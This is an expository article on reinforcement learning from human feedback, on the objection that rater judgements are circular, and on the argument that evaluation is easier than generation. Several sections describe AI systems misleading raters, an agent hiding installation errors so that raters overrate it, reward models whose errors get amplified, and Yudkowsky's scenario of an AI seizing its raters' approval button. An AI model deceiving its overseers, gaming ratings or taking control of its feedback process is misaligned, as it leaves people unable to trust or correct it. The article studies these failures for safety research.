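# Human feedback as ground truth in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the circularity problem

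## How RLHF turns human judgements into a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, who may be hired contractors, experts or ordinary users, compare the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and soon applied it to language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes it as the main approach to fine-tuning, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

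Developers like RLHF because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, dealt with tasks "defined by human judgments", where asking people is the only way to learn what deserves a reward. Critics object that this reliance on human judgement is circular. If raters supply the information about which outputs are good, they must already be able to tell good from bad, so the method depends on the judgements it is meant to improve. How serious this problem is depends on how the training procedure uses those judgements.

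### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The team began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting policy. A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Given the same prompt many times, it produces some responses more often than others.

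For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model trained on these comparisons is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

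P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

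Suppose that 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The raters' choices are most probable when the formula gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, that is, when 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.75. The odds of A over B are then three to one, and d is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. Now suppose the question is about the right dose of a medicine, and A is wrong while B is correct. The gap is still ln 3 because the formula includes the raters' preferences but not correctness, so the correct answer scores 1.10 points lower. Both answers may even be wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown.

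The example is a little idealised. In a real reward model, one network computes all the scores rather than storing a separate one for every answer, so whatever it learns from one comparison also affects its scores for answers that no rater has seen. RLHF relies on this because the next step needs far more scores than people could give.

In that last step the policy writes answers to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. Raters take no part. Training on the score alone tends to go wrong, since a policy that wanders far from familiar text can find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, Ouyang and colleagues maximised the average of

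r(x, y) − β · log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. (They also experimented with an extra term that keeps the model in practice on ordinary text.)

The trained policy depends heavily on the choice of β. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(d/β). If the gap d is again ln 3 and the starting policy gives A and B equally often, then with β at 1 the trained policy gives A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it gives A 59,049 times as often, so a three-to-one majority among raters becomes a near certainty in the model. How hard training pushes towards high-scoring outputs is usually called optimisation pressure, and the same ratings can produce quite different models under different amounts of it.

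### What developers want, what raters say, what the reward model predicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people ordinarily call "reward". R* is what developers want, such as a correct program. R^human is the judgement raters give, usually individually and with little time. R^train is the number that training maximises, usually a reward model's prediction of R^human.

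The reward model can fail to predict the raters' choices. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not used to train them, the models predicted 69.6% of preferences, not far below the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. More comparisons or a better network can narrow this gap between R^train and R^human, but not the gap between R^human and R*, because a reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would also reproduce every rater's mistakes.

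In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking computer programs relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They designed a reward, R^train, to imitate this habit by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. R^train predicted human verdicts better than actual correctness did. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness, defined as passing all the tests.

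### Ratings in 2026

Companies publish little about how they collect ratings, and Lambert counts this among the most opaque parts of the process. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, gave a more concrete view, based on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system that OpenAI's reviewers use. OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors on this work, and they read real conversations with ChatGPT.

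A reviewer first reads a user's prompt, sometimes alongside a summary of the user's past requests, and then summarises what the user seems to want ChatGPT to do. Finally, the reviewer rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses. According to one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives useful and accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with users when they are wrong. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

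The reviewer's summary of intent in the middle stage is a guess, because the reviewer is not the user, and the rating that follows can be no better than that guess. Ouyang and colleagues conceded the same weakness in their 2022 study, in which contractors judged responses to prompts that other people had written. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such ratings still influence the leading models. Developers also use feedback from AI models, as well as verifiable rewards where an automatic check such as a test suite exists. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

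### The circularity objection

The objection has no single canonical author, and the people who press it tend to stress different parts. As an argument with premises it goes roughly like this:

1. RLHF rewards an output to the degree that a reward model predicts raters will prefer it.
2. What the reward model knows about which outputs are good comes from raters' judgements.
3. So training favours correct outputs over incorrect ones only where raters can already tell them apart.
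4. Developers want models that are right even where raters cannot reliably tell right from wrong.
5. To find out whether training has achieved this, developers ask raters again.

RLHF relies on the judgement it is meant to improve. It cannot make a model's judgement better than its raters', and the model learns their mistakes without anyone being able to notice.

Premise 1 only describes the procedure. Premise 2 is close to a description but slightly overstated, because the reward model starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text, and its scores may reflect that training as well as the raters' judgements. If they do, premise 3 no longer follows from premise 2.

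Something like premise 3 appears in the technical literature as a condition for RLHF to succeed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two strong assumptions behind RLHF: that raters recognise good performance, and that reward models faithfully represent raters' preferences. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reject the first assumption for difficult tasks. They call the problem fundamental, meaning that a method that fully overcame it would no longer be a form of RLHF.

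The conclusion bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The **ceiling claim** is that a model trained on human judgements cannot become better than those judgements. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect superhuman abilities to come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience, which they contrast with an era of human data. They criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good. Relying on such rewards, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". The word "usually" makes this weaker than the ceiling claim, which allows no exceptions. "Better than those judgements" is also ambiguous, because a model might beat any single rater and still fall short of the raters' pooled verdicts.

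The **inherited-error claim** is that training copies the raters' mistakes into the model and may amplify them. Casper and colleagues describe the usual mathematical model of feedback, in which each rating depends on a person, an example and some random noise. Random noise averages out over many ratings, but systematic errors that raters share and repeat do not. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres on this problem. It argues that RLHF relies on the assumption that feedback is independent noise centred on a ground truth (whatever the procedure treats as the correct answer), and that this assumption fails in realistic social settings.

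*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a theorem about an evaluator who cannot observe the truth and can only give feedback based on a best guess. If that feedback contains errors during training, and the way the errors arise is learnable, then a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in undesirable ways. Roughly, an agent that can learn the pattern of errors gets more reward by predicting the evaluator than by reporting the facts. The theorem does not cover errors without a learnable pattern.

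The **no-independent-test claim** is that nobody can tell whether training worked, because people check the result with the same kind of judgement used to train the model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which answers they preferred. The contractors chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, but both groups could still share a blind spot. The team also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This came closer to an outside check, although people graded those answers too.

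The three claims often go together, but each can be true while the other two are false, as a few invented cases show.

Suppose club players compare chess moves. They never prefer the worse move, but once play gets strong enough they can no longer see a difference and call it a tie. A tie gives a reward gap of zero, so training no longer favours either move, and the policy stops improving at the limit of what the players can see. Human judgement does set a ceiling in this case, even though the players made no mistakes for the policy to inherit. Anyone with a chess engine can measure how far the policy falls short of stronger play.

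Suppose instead that raters judge short computer programs well, cannot follow long ones, and all believe that every fourth year is a leap year. The policy learns to write correct code from the short programs, and the skill carries over to long programs, which it handles better than even the raters' pooled judgement. This makes the ceiling claim false. But the policy also wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year every time, as the inherited-error claim predicts. An ordinary test suite written by someone other than the raters would reveal both results.

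Last, suppose that scholars rate proposed readings of badly worn inscriptions. The policy learns regularities in the script and restores lost lines correctly more often than the scholars can. Their ability puts no ceiling on its performance and it inherits none of their errors, but nobody will ever find this out because no undamaged copy survives.

### The withheld answer key

Researchers can test human supervision independently, at least in experiments. They choose questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from the raters and the model, run the supervision, and then check the results against the answers.

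Wen and colleagues used two answer keys, one for a reading task and one for a programming task. In the reading task, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. The key came from three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests, while the key consisted of about 34 tests per problem. The training reward used two of those tests, but the rest stayed hidden. Raters earned more when their verdicts matched the key.

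With an answer key, researchers can measure separately how often the policy is right, how often raters approve of its answers, and how often they approve of wrong answers. Approval alone would have been misleading here, because it rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

A withheld answer key still depends on human judgement. Several people produced the key for the reading task, with more time than the raters had. The key works as a test because it draws on something the raters lacked, so it can exist only where somebody can get the answer. Developers who care about questions that no available expert can answer have to argue by analogy. They handicap the raters, measure what happens, and assume that the gap between a hurried reader and a patient one resembles the gap between an expert and a far more capable model. That assumption may well be wrong. Casper and colleagues warn that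 the ways people misjudge superhuman systems are very difficult to model.

### Evidence of the truth, or the standard of correctness

An answer key also assumes that there is an answer. There is one for a medication dose, but probably not for how cheerful a chatbot should sound, or at least not one that exists apart from what somebody wants. A human judgement can therefore play two different roles in RLHF. It can be evidence, which is useful only to the extent that it tracks a fact that holds whatever the rater thinks, or it can be the standard that determines what counts as correct. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, R* has its value before anyone gives a rating in the first case, while somebody's judgement determines R* in the second.

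*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the role of raters more finely. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public whose decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. The table lists four of Coyne's examples, and its last column shows what each role implies about error.

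| Question for the rater | Role that Coyne recommends | What could make one rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot right about a medication dose? | Evidence about a fact | The pharmacology |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | What the community actually finds offensive |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers, perhaps mixed with evidence | What the designers want |
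| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Nothing outside the panel's decision, provided it is a reasonable one |

In the middle two rows, the standard is the judgement of someone other than the individual rater. A contractor can be wrong about what a community finds offensive or what tone a company wants. Coyne places InstructGPT here because its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. In work from the same year, Anthropic let contractors interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

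The raters' role also determines how to interpret their disagreement. When they are reporting a fact, there is one right answer and a split vote is noise. But if they represent a community, the split is part of what the designers wanted to know, and a majority vote discards that information.

The three claims in the circularity objection apply fully where ratings serve as evidence, but they apply differently where the judgement itself is the standard. If the standard is a panel's decision, no policy can do better than comply with it perfectly, so the ceiling claim is true by definition and is no longer an objection. The proper test is then to ask the panel again.

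Real rating tasks seldom separate questions of evidence from questions of taste. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne observes that contractors could not know from this instruction whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. The Project Lily guide's criteria include both accuracy and appropriate warmth, which is a matter of taste. If a reviewer's overall preference then becomes a single reward, warmth can compensate for inaccuracy.

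## The case that errors in the judgements become the goal

The most serious objection to relying on raters is that training can turn their mistakes into the model's goal. Raters who report on matters of fact will sometimes be wrong. This is not alarming in itself, since measuring instruments are sometimes wrong too, but raters' mistakes also change the model they are judging.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the research institute MIRI, makes this case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI far more capable than people will kill everyone. Two of its points directly concern human feedback.

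Point 18 is that no sensory signal reliably shows whether an output was "aligned", meaning what the operators wanted. A reward is a number produced by some physical process, such as a rater reading a screen and pressing a key. A good output can produce a high number, but so can deceiving the rater or taking control of the keyboard. The number is the same in each case, so a model that pursues it has no incentive to get it the way the operators intended.

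According to point 20, raters' errors are regular and predictable, so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. On most examples, the hypothesis that raters reward correct answers makes the same prediction as the hypothesis that they reward answers that look correct to someone in a hurry. Where the two differ, the second fits the ratings better. For example, the program checkers in Wen and colleagues' pilot study relied on a few simple tests. A more capable learner makes the problem worse, because it is better at telling the two hypotheses apart. Averaging ratings also doesn't remove errors that raters share, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that distress among raters could be one source of such errors.

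Yudkowsky contrasts errors in a model's goal with false beliefs about the world. A model that is wrong about physics makes bad predictions, and training corrects it. If a model's goal fits the ratings but not what its developers want, its predictions don't suffer, so training doesn't correct the goal. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill the raters. This is an extreme case, and it is not obvious what it implies for a reward model that is only slightly wrong.

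### How wrong a reward model can safely be

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a written dialogue on this question, in which Eli Tyre doubts point 20 and John Wentworth defends it. Tyre expects a biased reward model to be wrong in some places and to lose some value there, and he asks why that should be catastrophic.

Wentworth replies that "bias" is a misleading word, because it suggests data that are a little off. He says a reward model can be a little off, but it has to be "approximately-correct everywhere". To see why, suppose an answer x has real worth v(x) and score r(x), and the two never differ by more than e. The score overstates the top-scoring answer's worth by at most e and understates the best answer's worth by at most e. The top-scoring answer is therefore worth at most 2e less than the best one, however strongly training optimises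 for the score.

Now suppose the scores are exactly right except for one worthless answer that scores 10 points too high. The starting policy gives this answer once in a million tries, so a check of a thousand random answers would almost certainly miss it. Let all the other answers score the same. Training with a drift penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(10/β). With β at 1, the trained model gives it about 2% of the time. With β at 0.5, it gives it more than 99% of the time. The average error was tiny throughout. (Mistakes about bad answers do no harm as long as the scores stay low, a loophole that Wentworth also mentions.)

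A commenter on the dialogue thought this too pessimistic. If an answer's score is its real worth plus an independent error, and extremely good answers are less rare than extreme errors, then selecting harder for the score keeps raising the real worth. The commenter and Drake Thomas had proved theorems to this effect. Another commenter objected that the error usually depends on the worth, and the first agreed that independence is a very strong assumption.

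Wentworth thinks real ratings are often a poor guide even to the rater's own experience. After a day at a theme park, he says, the queues were 95% of the time he spent there but perhaps 30% of what he remembers. A rating given on the way home would therefore give the queues too little weight.

Tyre also argues that training selects for accidental misstatements that raters cannot detect, because raters penalise the ones they catch and reward the ones they miss. This process requires no intention to deceive. As an invented example, suppose that a policy makes 100 misleading statements in every 1,000 answers, 90 of them crude enough for raters to catch and 10 too subtle. Each round of training halves the number of crude ones and doubles the number of subtle ones. After three rounds, about 11 crude ones and 80 subtle ones remain. Raters see a fall from 90 cases to 11, but the total has fallen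 only from 100 to 91.

Tyre raises and then drops the idea of avoiding this problem by having people rate a fixed collection of descriptions, none written by the policy. Developers would use the ratings to train a reward model, and optimizing against it would still push the policy toward that model's mistakes.

Wentworth then asks whether a trillion examples of happy people might pin down happiness well enough. He expects an AI to learn a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples, but he worries about which concept the AI's planning will use as its target. During training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward than pursuing happiness whenever the two diverge. An AI whose target was the rating process might, once deployed, lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button.

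Tyre objects that training would punish this sort of behaviour, for example in simulations. Wentworth answers that an AI that understood its training accurately would know that the simulated people are not the ones whose ratings count. It would leave them alone because the real raters would disapprove, but it would restrain the real raters when it got the chance.

The safe outcome is delicate because, as Tyre puts it, the AI has to generalise far enough to get from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to a rule against harming people, but not so far that it infers the rating process behind all the examples. He more or less accepts the logic but doubts that arguments of this kind predict much about real systems. GPT-4 looked to him more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a single target.

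The two also roughly agree that the problem would go away if raters knew everything, although Wentworth adds that training would still not determine whether the AI pursued happiness or ratings that indicate it. In practice raters do not know everything, so developers might hope to identify the errors from the ratings and subtract them.

### What choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.

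A rater sees two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the confident answer is correct and the hesitant one is wrong. In the second, the confident answer is wrong and the hesitant one is correct. The rater picks the confident answer both times. Each row of the table gives an explanation for both choices.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What a model should therefore produce |
|---|---|---|
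| Confident answers | Picks whatever serves that aim best | Confident answers |
| Hesitant answers | Picks whatever serves that aim worst | Hesitant answers |
| Nothing in particular | Picks confident answers out of habit | Anything |
| Correct answers | Mistakes confidence for correctness | Correct answers |

More ratings of the same kind would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and any reward function still fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

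Preferring the simplest explanation cannot separate a set of wants from its opposite, even though the explanation that pairs a want for hesitant answers with a rater who always defeats their own aims seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The explanations in the top three rows are hardly longer than that. For the first, a program needs only the behaviour plus an instruction to reward whatever the person does. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing takes only a few more characters.

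The sensible explanation in the bottom row must also specify how strongly confidence misleads this rater, on which topics, and why more on some than on others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex than the absurd explanations, though this part of their argument is a conjecture. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is short.

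They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. People rely on such assumptions whenever they agree that somebody has made a mistake. RLHF builds one in through the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats choices as noisy attempts to pick the better answer. Under this assumption, raters who consistently prefer confident answers must want confidence, as in the top row of the table.

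For factual questions, the missing assumption may be uncontroversial. Nearly everyone would agree that a rater judging a medication dose wants the correct one, but a developer can use that assumption only by finding out which doses are correct from a source other than the rater.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a little more hope for one type of bias, in which a user learns from experience but misperceives it. Suppose two slot machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time, and a player notices 90% of wins but also mistakes 30% of losses for wins. To this player, the machines seem to pay out 78% and 54% of the time. A player who saw every outcome correctly, at machines that really paid out at those rates, would make each sequence of choices with exactly the same probability, so someone who watches only the choices can't tell the two players apart.

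Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the player already believes. If an observer forces a machine to lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will give up on it, while a confident player who explains away bad news will keep playing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced losses can distinguish these two players as reliably as one likes. The test requires the observer to control what the player experiences, and it can fail for a player with a fixed misperception.

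### When raters see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) leave most of the rater's psychology out of their model. The rater knows their own preferences and chooses almost rationally, but sees only part of what the AI did. They form a belief about the rest and judge the AI's behaviour by how good they expect it to be.

With enough comparisons, standard RLHF then selects the policy that looks best on average, given what raters see and believe. Overestimation is the amount by which the expected worth exceeds the real worth, and underestimation is the shortfall in the opposite case. From these Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

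- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases average overestimation and looks better to raters.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces average underestimation but has a lower real worth.

Overjustification can do harm. For example, a doctoral student might meet an adviser for an hour a week and spend all of it proving how much work they did. The adviser would be better informed, but the two would never discuss what to do next.

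The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Under that assumption, if RLHF selects a policy that is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best to raters, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the best one.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives an example in which an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then choose to install a software package called CUDA. The rater sees only a log. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped after installing the driver or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

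The table gives average values in two settings. In the first, the trusting rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the second, the suspicious rater puts that chance at 90%, and CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time.

| What the agent does | Real worth, trusting rater | Apparent worth, trusting rater | Real worth, suspicious rater | Apparent worth, suspicious rater |
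|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The trusting rater values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 for an agent that stopped and −5 for one that hid a failure, and a logged failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore looks best to the rater, at 4.5, although logging them is better. The rater overestimates the value of the hiding policy by 1.5, which is deceptive inflation.

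The suspicious rater values a silent log at −4.4, which is worse than an open failure. Stopping after installing the driver is the best policy, but it always produces a silent log. RLHF instead selects the agent that attempts a nearly hopeless installation and reports the errors, mainly because this proves that it is hiding nothing. Making raters more suspicious can thus replace one failure with another, in this case overjustification.

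Lang and colleagues point out that the discrepancy would vanish if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but real raters do not. The analysis may well overestimate them in other ways too, since it assumes that they weigh every possibility and judge by the average.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes a step in the argument that bad ratings lead to catastrophe. He argues that a reward leads an algorithm to adjust the network so that similar outputs become more likely, and does not give the model a goal. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, though nobody wants lifted paws for their own sake. A reward can therefore produce what the trainer wants without representing it. Developers do not know how to make a model care about its ratings, so Turner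 sees little reason to treat that as the default. A model that acquires decent values early in training might even act to preserve them later.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In point 16 of his list, he argues that training on an exact objective does not create a model that pursues that objective, and he compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them care about it above all. In point 20, he describes what would happen if a model did end up maximising its ratings. Wentworth acknowledges in the dialogue that point 20 could be true even if training on labelled examples of happiness simply works.

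Turner's objection therefore shows that the worst scenarios, in which an AI seizes control of its raters, are not guaranteed. It does much less to address ordinary errors, because when raters approve a wrong answer, the update still strengthens whatever produced it, whether or not the model has a goal. The selection argument still holds for the same reason. Turner himself expects the main difficulty to be that training signals may instil values nobody wanted, and systematic errors in the signal seem a likely way for that to happen.

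### Crediting ratings to what raters believed they saw

Another reply is to keep the ratings but change how developers interpret them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attributing each rating to the behaviour the rater believed they saw. If a rater approves of a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball, the approval is good evidence that the rater likes grasping.

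Their example about computer code shows how this can work. Suppose a rater gives one program 2 points because the code is valid and they see nothing else of note, but they have missed a security vulnerability. The rater gives a second program −3 points because it is equally valid but has a vulnerability they noticed. (The points are invented for illustration.) Validity is then worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. A developer who knows what the rater perceived can work out that the first program deserves −3, which is a better judgement than the rater's.

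If the rater had never noticed a vulnerability in any program, the ratings would contain no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities. A reward function that gave higher reward to programs with vulnerabilities would fit the ratings just as well. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom in the choice of reward function the ambiguity, and prove conditions under which it disappears. Roughly, what raters perceive across all the examples has to cover every combination of features that matters.

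Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this correction on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. It found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. The exception was the trusting rater in the CUDA example, where the corrected method still produced a policy that hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to this rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average of the rewards for success with and without suppression. The method succeeded with the suspicious rater, but Lang and colleagues attribute this to luck because the theory predicts some ambiguity there too.

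The larger difficulty is finding out what real raters believed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here, because the same rating of 2 points could come from someone who missed the vulnerability or from someone who saw it and did not mind. An account of the rater's beliefs resolves this ambiguity, but it has to come from a source other than the ratings. Lang and Forré show that an imperfect model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, which might contain the concepts that raters use. This proposal is preliminary, and they leave experiments to others.

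## The case that judging is easier than producing

The circularity objection is strongest if raters need the skill that training is supposed to give the model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. If recognising it is enough, a model can learn to do things that none of its raters can do, without harmful circularity.

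### Teaching a backflip

The best-known demonstration in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two clips of it, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The reward model and the policy trained simultaneously as new comparisons came in. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

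OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The person contributed some 900 bits of information, about enough to store a sentence of 110 characters. This feedback indicated only which behaviour was better, and the robot learned how to move its joints by trial and error.

The demonstration is a little less striking than it sounds, because the researchers who gave the feedback could also program a backflip. They spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced one that worked, though it was less elegant.

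The final formula for that reward function is one line of arithmetic, which multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and two other quantities. But doing the backflip takes a neural network that controls the joints from moment to moment. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that for many problems the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it, so it should take fewer examples to learn. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why learning a reward model and then running reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the policy to the same data directly.

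Contractors with no knowledge of the method also did well. They read a description of one or two sentences and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons, without seeing the task's real score, did nearly as well as agents trained on that score. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

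In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level. When a program answered the comparisons correctly instead, the agent eventually did about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing to judge.

### How general the advantage is

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 work, later turned its premise into a general argument. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, he argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones without knowing how to build one, and employers can assess a year's work in much less than a year.

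Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because both would reject most papers. The reviewers did better than that, but not by a wide margin, and their agreement may partly reflect shared tastes. Leike claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper will get into NeurIPS than to write one that does.

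Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether scrambled data contains one. Food supplements are a more ordinary exception because buyers cannot measure what is in the pills, and Leike notes that the market is often full of poor products.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks can also judge what they cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that language models could learn to recognize valid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a set of linked points once and return to the start, without being able to generate them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used comparisons between pairs of answers to train models on tasks that have no automatic check. The trained model's win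 rate against the original was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. The advantage of judging may therefore grow with model size, although a win shows only that a judge preferred the answer, not that it was correct.

### Answers that come with a proof

The argument sounds most secure when it draws on computer science. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, most people would have to try one divisor after another. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order succeeds on the twenty-fourth. But anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. Wei gives Sudoku as another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

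Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if there is a fast checking procedure V with the following property:

the answer to x is yes exactly when some short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept

"Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. In the example, x is the question whether 8,633 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and 89 is a certificate. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve fast without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P, which would make their solutions easier to check than to find.

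John Wentworth, who defended the pessimistic view of biased ratings in his dialogue with Tyre, thinks people read too much into this. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the comparison shows only that checking is easier than solving *among problems where checking is easy*. His counterexample is that any beginner can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

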